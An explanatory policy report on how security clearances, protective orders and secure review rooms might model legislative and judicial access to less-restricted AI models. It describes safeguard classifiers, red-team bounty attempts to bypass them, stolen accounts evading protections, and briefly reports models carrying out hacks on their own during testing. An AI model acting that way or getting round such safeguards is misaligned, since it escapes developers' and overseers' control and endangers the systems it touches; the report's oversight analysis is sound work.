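# Security clearances, protective orders and secure review rooms as models for giving legislatures and courts access to restricted AI

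## What is restricted AI, and who can use it today?

Legislatures and courts often have to examine things that others want to keep secret. A congressional committee that checks an intelligence agency needs to read classified files. A judge in a dispute between two manufacturers may need to know how each company's product works. Both institutions can do this without making the secret public. Congress relies on security clearances, which are official findings that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Courts issue protective orders, which set who may see confidential material in a lawsuit and what they may do with it. Both also use secure review rooms, where people can examine material but cannot freely copy or remove it.

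In 2026 a similar problem arose with artificial intelligence. Developers, the companies that make and run AI models, began to offer some of their most capable models in two forms. The public form has safeguards (refusals, filters and monitoring) that limit what users can get from it. The less-restricted form answers some requests that the public form refuses, and only approved users can have it. Developers vet those users through trusted access programs, which they designed mainly for people who defend computer networks and for life scientists. Overseers are a different group, made up of legislatures, courts and the people who work for them, whose job includes checking the executive branch or a company.

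### One model, two forms

Anthropic provides the clearest example. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from public release. Anthropic instead gave it to a small group of network defenders and makers of critical software through Project Glasswing. In June the company put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

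Fable differs from Mythos in having a layer of classifiers, AI systems that screen requests for signs of misuse. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means querying a model on a large scale to train a competitor on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and expected them to flag some harmless requests. Even so, more than 95% of early Fable sessions never switched to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos. But Fable made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive cyber tasks when the classifiers were set to block requests outright.

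The versions current in late 2026 are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity questions in most applications now go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the two still share one underlying model, and they cost the same. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. A legislator's aide who uses Fable to analyze a budget or prepare hearing questions therefore loses almost nothing, but cannot get the model's full ability in hacking and in parts of biology.

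### What an applicant has to show

Any arrangement that lets a few people use something closed to everyone else has to settle five things:

- who is eligible
- what they may see or do
- where they may do it
- who keeps the record of what they did
- who punishes a breach

Developers settle all five by contract. For network defenders, Anthropic runs the Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI runs a scheme with two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, and OpenAI's help page comparing its tiers.

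| Tier | Approved work | Who may apply | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default cap on an organization's users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems to find their weaknesses; writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations | Up to 25 users; the US government takes part in the review |
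| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Vulnerability triage, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals, enterprises, governments | GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest flagship, keeps its standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorized security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Organizations | The specialized model GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |

Individuals and organizations apply to Anthropic for access through an online portal, where they verify their identity. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and accept the terms. Organizations also confirm that they have certain security measures in place. For Defense Access, they must use multi-factor login and replace their access keys at least every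 seven days. Red Team Access adds background checks, organization-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic.

Red Team applicants must also prove competence, and Anthropic publishes a separate list of requirements for government red teams. These teams must name their unit and lead, give an approximate headcount, and confirm that someone with authority over the target system authorizes each test in advance. They must also provide one piece of evidence, such as staff certifications or a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, but it sets no target for Specialized Access.

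Approval under the cyber program loosens only the cyber safeguards, so a verified security tester still faces the ordinary biology filters. Biologists go through the Life Sciences Verification Program. In June, Anthropic described plans to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards, but keep the cyber safeguards, for a small number of researchers from life science organizations. By August, the company had enrolled its first participants and was setting up the program in partnership with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. On its product page for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic invites life scientists to apply but, unlike on the cyber program's page, lists no tiers or required evidence.

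OpenAI asks for similar information in less detail. Its reviewers may ask about the applicant's organization, cybersecurity capabilities, planned defensive work and the workspace it will use. They also weigh the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which favors people who fix software. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. After approval, the looser settings stay off until an administrator enables them for particular users or projects.

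Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to designated accounts, the nearest equivalent to a secure room, which neither company uses. Anthropic ties approval to one organization, and for the two higher tiers only members of the team named in the application may join. OpenAI limits use to the workspace or project in the approval and bars the customer from giving outsiders access.

The developer keeps most of the record of use. By default, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos models for 30 days. It has promised to use the data only for safety, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it afterwards in almost all cases. Some customers already have an exemption, known as zero data retention. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would run automated safety checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI handles retention separately from access, and Daybreak approval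 does not exempt a customer from retention by default.

Developers also decide how to punish misuse. Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw" access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI claims broader powers in the terms attached to its application form, which appear in English on its Albanian-language page, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, under the program's earlier name, Trusted Access for Cyber. The terms let OpenAI take any action it thinks necessary to protect its services "or its business", including suspending a customer without a refund. Customers must also cover OpenAI's losses if somebody misuses their credentials, except for government bodies legally barred from agreeing to do so.

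### Where an investigation would fit

None of these programs explicitly includes or excludes legislatures or courts. Anthropic lets a "government team" apply as an organization. OpenAI went further on September 10, 2026, when it announced a purchasing agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's buying agency, and made the same offer to state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) commits the company to approving "every verified government entity" for Daybreak Blue and letting government defenders request Red. On a natural reading, the House of Representatives and a federal district court are both government entities. A legislature could expect access to Blue almost automatically, but Blue keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, and does not include the less-restricted version.

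The harder obstacle is the purpose for which the AI may be used. OpenAI's additional terms for governments cover "lawful, authorized defensive cybersecurity work" in support of "an approved government mission, government environment, or government-validated protected infrastructure". They do not define an approved mission or identify who approves it. The office that protects Congress's own network would easily fit this wording, but an investigative committee probably would not.

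Suppose a committee wants to find out whether a developer's public model refuses everything the developer claims, and how much damage the model could do if the refusals failed. The committee would want to run the public and less-restricted versions side by side. This would be research on the developer and would not directly protect anyone's network. If the developer still gave the committee access, it would by default keep a record of the investigators' questions for 30 days, and it could close their account. Anthropic's promise about safety-only use would offer some protection, though it is a company's promise about its own conduct.

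Or suppose the committee suspects that an agency has left a sensitive database open to attack. Both companies require users to have authorization before testing any system they do not own, so the committee would need permission from the agency it was investigating, or some legal authority that the developer accepted instead.

Court-appointed experts come somewhat closer to qualifying. An expert who analyzes malware for a judge is doing work that both Defense Access and Daybreak Blue list, and either developer might approve that person as an independent researcher. The application would still not cover the court's authority over the work. Anthropic might also treat the analysis as work for a client, which needs a separate approval.

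Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* on December 2 that House Democrats had signaled plans to investigate AI companies, after models carried out hacks on their own during testing. Investigators might well need to use those models directly to check the companies' explanations, but no published program offers access for that purpose.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

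The executive branch has a route of its own. In Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Donald Trump told several departments to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Trump also told the departments to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

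1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered one.
2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, under conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who receive it early.

The order expressly says it does not authorize any compulsory license or pre-approval. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a client memo by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, advised developers that they could still lose government contracts or a place among the trusted partners if they stayed out. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable and Mythos. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, took this as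 a clear message about how voluntary the scheme was.

In the order, "agencies" means executive departments and agencies. A separate provision directs the Department of Homeland Security to ease access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate, for agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of infrastructure such as rural hospitals. The order does not mention Congress or the courts. A state legislature might qualify as a state authority, but it would get access only to defend its own systems. The order therefore serves the executive branch, which also has a say in who else gets early access to a new model. An oversight body that wanted to become a trusted partner would need the cooperation of the branch it oversees.

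Executive agencies have used such access. People familiar with the matter told DiMolfetta (2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*) that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, had full use of Mythos Preview by mid-June.

Outsiders know little about how the framework operates. In August the White House had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Even the companies at an early-August meeting could not scan or photograph the document, sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told The Daily Signal (*SCOOP*, 2026) it was "disappointing" that the White House had blocked the release. In the same article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy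 group, said there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works.

### What Congress has had

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber in two separate classified sessions, a committee aide confirmed to Axios (*OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*). OpenAI was then releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. The company said it had held several such briefings with House and Senate committees that week.

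In May, Anthropic executives gave members of the same committee a live demonstration of Mythos finding and reasoning through software vulnerabilities. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* attributes this account to an aide who attended and called the event one of the first live demonstrations for Congress. Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, received a briefing on Mythos from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, which their committee oversees.

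Claims that congressional committees "tested" Mythos go beyond this evidence. They seem to conflate two statements in an April Politico story, which Rajan summarized for Reuters in *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*. Reuters could not confirm the story. According to the story, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the executive branch, was testing Mythos, while staff on at least three committees had "held or requested briefings". In the confirmed sessions, too, the companies gave explanations or demonstrations, and nobody describes a member or an aide using the model. The presenter of a demonstration picks the task, so a committee can learn that a model is powerful but cannot check the developer's account of where it fails or what it does when its safeguards are off.

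Congress does have ordinary chatbots. Both chambers have cleared Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House has also cleared Claude, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licenses in 2025, and about half are in use. House guidance forbids staff to enter constituents' information into a chatbot, use one to make personnel decisions or let one finalize legislation. Most of the staff interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody the reporters asked could name anyone either chamber had disciplined for breaking them. Congress moved fast partly to keep pace with the executive branch. If it does not, a person familiar with House operations told the Post, "then we're not performing effective oversight".

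### The case for overseers' access, and the case against

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes the fullest argument for giving overseers more access. Its 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group might use AI to seize power. One of the main routes is exclusive access. If only a head of state or a company's executives can use the strongest systems, they may gain an advantage in strategy, hacking or weapons design that no other institution can match. To prevent this, the report recommends sharing capabilities that are too dangerous for the public with auditors, safety institutes and representatives of the executive and the legislature, while several parties monitor their use. For general intellectual and strategic work, it recommends giving trusted outsiders the same level of access as the head of state. Where developers will not share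 access, it recommends that trusted outsiders at least be able to monitor use through saved logs and transcripts.

The recommendation varies by capability, which weakens it as a case for giving Congress Mythos. Forethought wants strategic ability shared widely, but wants hacking ability to go first to those who secure critical systems, which is roughly what the cyber programs do now. Any congressional office can already get most of the shared model's general ability by subscribing to Fable. So the argument about keeping pace supports ordinary subscriptions, and perhaps a place in the 30-day early window, more than lifting the cyber or biology safeguards. The better argument for lifting those is that someone outside the executive and the company should be able to check what each of them says about a dangerous capability, or at least read the record of how they used it.

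Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) takes a similar position. It notes that legislatures "often lack access and capacity" and that developers cannot make up for this because government contracts often require them to keep no data. It proposes logs of government AI use that count as federal records, automatic alerts to oversight bodies, more auditing capacity at the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit agency), and training and custom tools for lawmakers and judges. It does not specifically propose giving Congress less-restricted models.

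The reason for having two versions is also an argument against granting access. Anthropic believes that the same request can be useful from a security professional and dangerous from a criminal, and that models of this class could give attackers help they could not find elsewhere. The company therefore worked hard to make Fable difficult to trick, including through an outside bounty program in which more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal way around the classifiers. Someone who steals an approved account can bypass much of that protection. Each added user is another person who might misuse the model and another account that could be stolen, and unauthorized users did gain access to Mythos Preview.

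How much risk overseers would add depends on how many of them get access and how well they follow the rules. By the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it had already extended Glasswing to about 150 new organizations in more than fifteen countries. One more team of 25, with background checks and managed devices, would add little to that total. Entitling every congressional office to access would add far more, and the Post's evidence suggests that congressional staff can ignore the rules for ordinary chatbots without consequence.

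## How do congressional staff get clearances, and what may they then see?

The executive branch decides which congressional aides to grant security clearances, including aides to the committees that investigate it. Congress decides how many aides may apply and disciplines those who break the rules. Members of Congress do not need clearances.

### Why members are exempt

Members of Congress do not need security clearances. *Security Clearance Process* (2023), from the Congressional Research Service, explains that the Constitution lists the qualifications for serving in Congress, and that adding a clearance to them would require an amendment. A federal statute also exempts members, Supreme Court justices and federal judges appointed by the president from the clearance rules, and by tradition the executive treats people in these posts as trustworthy. Court staff such as law clerks do need clearances,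 as do magistrate judges, under Justice Department regulations republished by CustomsMobile, a site that carries federal rules.

Exempt members must still meet the need-to-know rule, under which a person sees only what a particular task requires. A 2012 Air Force instruction, summarized by the Federation of American Scientists, illustrates how one service applied the rule. Every newly elected member automatically qualified for sensitive compartmented information (SCI), intelligence material that needs separate approval beyond a Top Secret clearance. Members of the defense committees could also learn about nearly all of the Pentagon's special access programs, which have even tighter controls. Other members needed the Pentagon's agreement, and the Pentagon told only a select few about the most sensitive programs.

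Members rely on aides to read long files and brief them on what matters. Unlike members, aides do not hold constitutional office, so both chambers require them to have a clearance and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

### One aide's application

An aide to a House member cannot apply for a security clearance alone. The member must decide that the job requires one and send a request on official letterhead to the House Sergeant at Arms, whose Office of House Security handles the paperwork. For a committee aide, the chair makes the request. *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, published in 2020 by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), says the applicant has 30 days to complete the forms and must meet with the Sergeant at Arms's staff. The Office of Senate Security does similar work for the Senate.

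Neither office investigates anyone or issues a clearance. The executive branch does both, and ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023) points out the constitutional tension in this arrangement, since Congress is supposed to oversee that branch. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, conducts about 95% of the executive branch's background investigations.

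Once the investigation is complete, an agency decides whether the person is eligible, a step called adjudication. In the executive branch, the agency that sponsors the applicant usually decides. For congressional staff, DCSA generally does. *Adjudications*, DCSA's account of the process, lists Senate and House staff among the people it serves. *DoD Directive 5105.42* (2025) gives DCSA power to grant, deny, suspend or revoke eligibility, including for SCI. DCSA's director reports to the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security. According to POGO, an intelligence agency may decide on SCI instead. An aide who will question the Pentagon's intelligence spending therefore probably needs a favorable decision from the Pentagon or an intelligence agency.

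Adjudicators apply the same 13 guidelines to congressional staff as to executive branch employees. These include foreign influence, debts, drug use, criminal conduct and past handling of protected information. One bad fact does not automatically disqualify an applicant, since adjudicators consider how recent it is, whether it forms a pattern and what might mitigate it. An applicant who is denied a clearance can appeal, normally within the executive branch, and courts generally do not review the outcome. The House Sergeant at Arms can help an aide prepare an appeal but cannot file it for them. DCSA also lets an employer ask it to reconsider a year after the final decision.

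If the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency approves a House aide for a clearance, the Sergeant at Arms schedules a security briefing. The aide must attend it, sign the nondisclosure agreement and take the House secrecy oath before opening a classified file.

### How long it takes

No official figure is public for how long congressional staff clearances take to process. House appropriators asked the Sergeant at Arms for average and median times in their report for fiscal 2020. The Sergeant at Arms produced a report but marked it as controlled unclassified information, which limited its release. This account comes from *FY2027 Legislative Branch Appropriations Proposals* (2026) by the American Governance Institute (AGI), a group that proposes reforms to Congress. AGI also writes that congressional staff "can wait a year or more". It is campaigning for faster clearances and offers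 no data for this claim, but it is also asking the House to publish the data that would test the claim.

Government-wide figures make a long wait plausible. In fiscal 2019, the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases took 172 days on average, against a goal of 114, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* from February 2026 records testimony from a Government Accountability Office (GAO) witness that a Top Secret clearance takes over 200 days, 80% longer than the goal. These numbers may be somewhat off. According to GAO, inspectors general found that several intelligence organizations recorded their processing times inaccurately and that the State Department reported bad data for 2019.

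Slow clearances hurt Congress more than they hurt an executive agency. House members serve two-year terms, so an aide who waits a year for a clearance goes without it for half the member's term. Executive branch employees can sometimes start work on an interim clearance while the investigation continues, but House aides cannot. The House also refuses to process clearance requests from a retiring member's office during the member's last year.

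### How many aides may have one

Both chambers try to limit cleared staff to "the absolute minimum required" for official business. The table gives the limits for members' own offices, most of them taken from the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress*, updated on May 29, 2026. That report omits the Senate's 2021 SCI rule because it relies on the Senate's November 2020 security manual.

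| | House member's office | Senator's office |
|---|---|---|
| Basic allowance | 2 cleared aides | 2 cleared aides |
| Additions | None listed | 1 fellow or detailee from the executive branch who already has a clearance; 1 cleared system administrator; 1 more aide for senators on certain panels |
| Exceptions | None listed | The majority or minority leader may grant a waiver |
| SCI | Not available | 1 aide |
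| Interim clearances | Not available | Not available as of 2020 |

A senator gets another cleared aide by serving on Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, or the Appropriations subcommittees for defense or foreign operations.

The House limit allows at most 870 cleared personal aides across 435 voting members. The Senate's basic allowance permits up to 200, or 400 if every senator also had the fellow and the system administrator. The true numbers could be much lower, because a member may choose to clear nobody and some applicants will be waiting or will have failed.

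The ceilings also do not cover committee staff. Each chair decides which committee positions require clearances, and there is no published total. Formally, a minority-party committee aide therefore needs the majority's chair to request the clearance. An aide shared between a committee and a member's office counts as personal staff, so a House member cannot get around the SCI bar by splitting an aide's job.

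In 2020, POGO found a public count of cleared staff for the Senate but not for the House. In April 2019, 637 Senate staff had active clearances, and 284 of them had Top Secret clearances with SCI access. Personal aides could not hold SCI access at the time, so those 284 must have worked for committees, party leaders or other Senate offices.

### What a cleared aide may see

Even with a clearance, an aide must show a need to know for each item or category, and Congress and the executive branch disagree about who decides whether the aide has one. According to POGO, congressional rules leave the decision to the relevant congressional office, while the executive leaves it to the agency where the information originated. The agency has the practical advantage because it has the documents. Reformers have mostly accepted this. A 2019 Senate amendment on SCI access and AGI's 2026 proposal would both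 leave the decision with whoever holds the information. Agencies can also admit members of Congress but not their aides, as the Justice Department has done at one of its reading rooms.

Once information reaches Congress, committee rules govern who may see it, and they vary a good deal. The House Armed Services Committee promises access to any House member who asks, has the appropriate clearance where one applies, and has a need to know. Each of its own members may also designate one personal aide with a Top Secret clearance, plus an alternate, to review material. The House Intelligence Committee is much stricter. Its chair, after consulting the senior minority member, can give a member from outside the committee full access, partial access, a briefing or nothing. The committee also decides whether the visitor may take notes or bring a cleared aide, and it may limit access at the executive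 branch's request. It sometimes admits members of another committee to its closed sessions if that committee does the same in return.

When the Senate Intelligence Committee passes classified material to another committee or senator, its security director must record what the committee sent and who received it, so Congress itself keeps a basic usage log.

Senate staff may never discuss information above Secret in a senator's personal office, and the House requires Top Secret material to be stored in a certified secure facility. A cleared aide therefore often has to read a document where it is stored, rather than at a desk while drafting questions for a hearing.

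The House also requires every member and employee to take a secrecy oath, once per two-year Congress, before seeing classified information. They swear not to disclose it "except as authorized by the House of Representatives or in accordance with its Rules." The oath gives the House the power to authorize disclosure and does not mention the executive. Senators take no such oath, and a 1993 proposal to require one in both chambers failed. Senate staff, however, must sign nondisclosure agreements, and Senate Intelligence Committee staff must also agree under oath to follow the chamber's rules.

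The executive withholds some secrets even from most members of the intelligence committees. It usually reports covert operations to both full committees, but in certain situations the law lets it tell only the "Gang of Eight": the Speaker, the House minority leader, the Senate's majority and minority leaders, and the two leaders of each intelligence committee. By custom, it may report other especially sensitive intelligence activities to just the four committee leaders, known as the "Four Corners". Aides to members outside the group being told don't receive the information, whatever clearance they hold.

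### Who investigates a breach

Each chamber investigates its own staff. In the House, the Sergeant at Arms investigates suspected security violations. The member or committee chair who employs the aide typically imposes the penalty, which can range from a written reprimand to loss of clearance and dismissal. The House Ethics Committee can investigate certain leaks of intelligence-related information, including leaks by members.

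The Senate's security office investigates a violation by an aide and then judges whether it was deliberate. If the office finds that it was accidental, it either refers the case to the Senate Ethics Committee or recommends a penalty to the senator or committee that employs the aide. It may refer a deliberate violation to the Ethics Committee, the Justice Department or both. The Ethics Committee must also investigate leaks from the Senate Intelligence Committee.

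Congress controls the discipline of its aides, but the executive branch decides whether they get clearances. This protects aides from punishment by an agency they have embarrassed, though the executive can still withdraw their clearances. The weakness is that the person choosing the penalty may be the boss who requested the clearance and depends on the aide's work.

### The argument over SCI

When POGO published its primer in 2020, personal aides in both chambers were barred from seeing SCI, and only 37 of the 100 senators had any staff member who could see it. Some of those staff members were committee aides whose positions came from a 2004 resolution, which the Senate passed 79 to 6. The resolution let each member of the Senate Intelligence Committee choose one committee employee as a personal representative, with the same access to records as other committee staff.

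In 2019 Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed an amendment to extend SCI access to one personal aide for each senator on the main national security panels, but he withdrew it. Murphy told Fitzpatrick, in Bloomberg Government's *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push*, that Mitch McConnell, then the majority leader, was the obstacle and never explained his objection. A Senate aide said in the same article that the chamber could change its policy at any time by updating its security manual. The executive branch could then refuse to clear the extra staff, but officials usually defer to the committees that set their budgets.

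In November 2021, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced that every senator could name one aide to apply for SCI access. First Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* (2021) reported broad bipartisan support. According to The Hill's *Senators’ personal office staffers to get top security clearance* (2021), this was in addition to existing allowances. The change would raise the Senate's basic ceiling from 200 cleared aides to 300.

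The House did not do the same. As of March 2026, AGI reported, its members' personal aides still could not use SCI access in their jobs, even if they already had it through earlier government work or service in the military reserves. AGI wants each member to have one aide who is eligible for SCI access.

Reformers mainly argue that members cannot properly oversee classified matters if none of their own aides may read the material. POGO's *Congress Must Strengthen National Security Oversight* (2019) described many House members on the defense and intelligence panels as overseeing the executive "blindfolded". Committee staff have access, but they work for the committee and its chair. Mandy Smithberger of POGO told Bloomberg Government that expert aides could help members judge whether officials were telling them the truth, for example after the US strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem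 Soleimani in January 2020. *Senate Should Expand Capacity to Conduct Oversight Over Classified Programs*, by POGO and the advocacy group Demand Progress, added that outside groups cannot fill the gap as they do in other policy areas, because they cannot see the material either.

Opponents have said much less in public, and some of their arguments are known mainly from reformers' replies. One objection is cost. The Congressional Budget Office judged that a proposal similar to Murphy's would have "no budgetary impact", and the agency granting a clearance pays for it. AGI argues that its House proposal would add no processing costs because Top Secret and SCI applicants go through the same investigation. That may be slightly optimistic, since the Congressional Research Service describes the standards for SCI as higher, but the sums are small either way. In 2023 DCSA charged other agencies $5,410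 for a standard investigation at the more thorough of its two usual levels. If all 435 House members named an aide who needed a new investigation, the total would be about $2.4 million. Choosing aides who already had Top Secret clearances would avoid most of that cost.

Leaks are the more serious worry. When the Pentagon dropped a screening questionnaire for members of Congress and some of their staff in 2021, an official told The Washington Times (2021) that the change could be "devastating" to secrecy. That dispute concerned special access programs, but the same fear applies to SCI. Clearing another 435 people would add little to the roughly 1.4 million who had Top Secret clearances in 2019, but one careless or disloyal aide can do a lot of damage. Reformers answer that need-to-know rules would still limit what each aide saw, and both POGO and AGI want more counterintelligence training.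 Critics also say Congress should reduce excessive classification instead of clearing more people, while POGO supports doing both.

The evidence favors giving each House member one SCI-eligible aide. The Senate has allowed this since 2021, the cost is minor, and the House already trusts committee aides with the same material. There is no public record of how the Senate's new aides have handled what they read. Such a record would be the best test of the argument that clearing more aides would lead to leaks.

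Apart from the Senate's SCI rule, the system looks much as it did in 2020. The House still allows two cleared aides per member, and the basic Senate allowance has not changed. The Pentagon's adjudication office is now called Adjudication and Vetting Services, and DCSA's *About Adjudication and Vetting Services (AVS)* still lists both chambers as customers. On certain committees, a pending House resolution would exempt from the two-aide limit employees who serve in the armed forces and already have a Defense Department clearance.

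## Can the executive cut off the people who oversee it?

The executive can largely cut off the people who oversee it. A president can withdraw an aide's clearance, and courts rarely examine the reasons. Since 2025, five federal trial judges have ruled that the president may not use this power to punish lawyers for their choice of clients, but the government appealed all five rulings. Officials can also tell Congress less, whatever clearances its staff hold. In June 2026, Commerce Department restrictions on two AI models led the developer to switch them off for everyone.

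### The Egan decision

Thomas Egan was a laborer at a Navy facility in Bremerton, Washington, that services Trident submarines. In 1983 the Navy denied him a clearance, citing convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two older convictions he had not disclosed, and his own statements about a drinking problem. The job required a clearance, so the Navy fired him. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an executive branch body that hears federal employees' challenges to their dismissal. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the board could review whether the Navy had good reason to deny the clearance.

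In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying Egan a clearance. The board could check whether the Navy had really denied it, whether the job needed one and whether Egan had received the procedure the law promised him. Blackmun (1988) gave two reasons. The narrower was that the civil service statute lists the actions the board may review, such as dismissals and pay cuts, and denying a clearance is not on the list. The broader was that the president's control over secret information comes mainly from the role of commander in chief and does not depend on Congress. Blackmun also described a clearance as a prediction of what someone might do, perhaps under pressure from others. He reasoned that an outside body without expertise cannot judge how much risk is acceptable, so nobody has a "right" to a clearance.

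In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, Blackmun added that courts are reluctant to intervene in this area "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". White dissented with two colleagues, arguing that the civil service laws already protected secrets without denying employees a hearing on the reasons for their dismissal.

Executive officials have since cited Egan to claim much wider powers. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) argued that the case began as a question about what Congress meant in a statute and that the Court strayed from that question. Fisher reviewed more than 180 later decisions, and the Federation of American Scientists (2009), summarizing the study, described Egan as a case that people often misunderstand.

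Courts have not settled whether they can hear constitutional challenges to clearance decisions. In *Webster v. Doe*, also from 1988, the Supreme Court let a fired CIA employee bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly barred them, but the case concerned a dismissal, not a clearance. Lower courts have struggled to reconcile it with *Egan*. Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, expressed doubt in 2018 about applying *Egan* to constitutional claims, as Goldberg notes in the Yale Law Journal. Yet in *Lee v. Garland* (2024) the same court refused to review an FBI employee's constitutional challenge to losing a clearance.

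Claims under ordinary employment law fare worse. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which covers three Midwestern states, rejected a former Homeland Security worker's claim that officials had stalled his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination. According to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026), the judges called Egan a "nonjurisdictional limit", meaning that courts can hear such a case but Egan still restricts what they may review.

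### The withdrawals of 2025

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the clearances of former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. He accused them of using their standing to influence an election. In February he told intelligence agencies to suspend clearances held by lawyers at Covington & Burling who had assisted Jack Smith, the special counsel who brought two criminal cases against Trump. Covington did not sue, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) recounted the episode in a ruling on another firm, WilmerHale.

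A March memorandum named 15 people, among them Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and the lawyer Mark Zaid. The White House said it was "no longer in the national interest" for them to have clearances, Newsday reported. Most had left government and had little practical need for a clearance, but Zaid needed one because his clients include intelligence officers and whistleblowers whose cases involve classified files.

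Trump also signed orders against several law firms. The orders targeted the firms' clearances, their access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts. Some firms made deals with the administration, while four sued and won, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026). The table covers those four and Zaid.

| Target | Main stated reason | Trial court ruling |
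|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | Work for Clinton's 2016 campaign; alleged discrimination in hiring | Permanent injunction, Judge Beryl Howell, May 2, 2025 |
| Jenner & Block | Rehiring a prosecutor from the Mueller investigation of Trump; alleged partisan legal work | Permanent injunction, Judge John Bates, May 23, 2025 |
| WilmerHale | Employing Robert Mueller and his colleagues | Permanent injunction, Judge Richard Leon, May 27, 2025 |
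| Susman Godfrey | Alleged "weaponizing" of the courts and harm to elections | Permanent injunction, Judge Loren AliKhan, June 27, 2025 |
| Mark Zaid | Clearance no longer in the national interest | Preliminary injunction, Judge Amir Ali, December 23, 2025 |

Howell (2025) wrote in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* that no president had issued such an order against a law firm before. Zaid's case is the most useful here because it concerns only clearances. The government argued that the executive has exclusive power over clearances. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that the government did not seriously dispute that it had denied Zaid the usual process because of his earlier clients.

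Ali reasoned that Egan bars courts from second-guessing a prediction that someone is a security risk, but not from asking whether the government made an individual assessment at all, and whether it skipped one in order to retaliate. On that basis, Ali found that Zaid would probably succeed on three grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*: the revocation punished Zaid for representing people opposed to the government, damaged Zaid's career and reputation without any hearing, and interfered with the clients' right to a lawyer of their choice.

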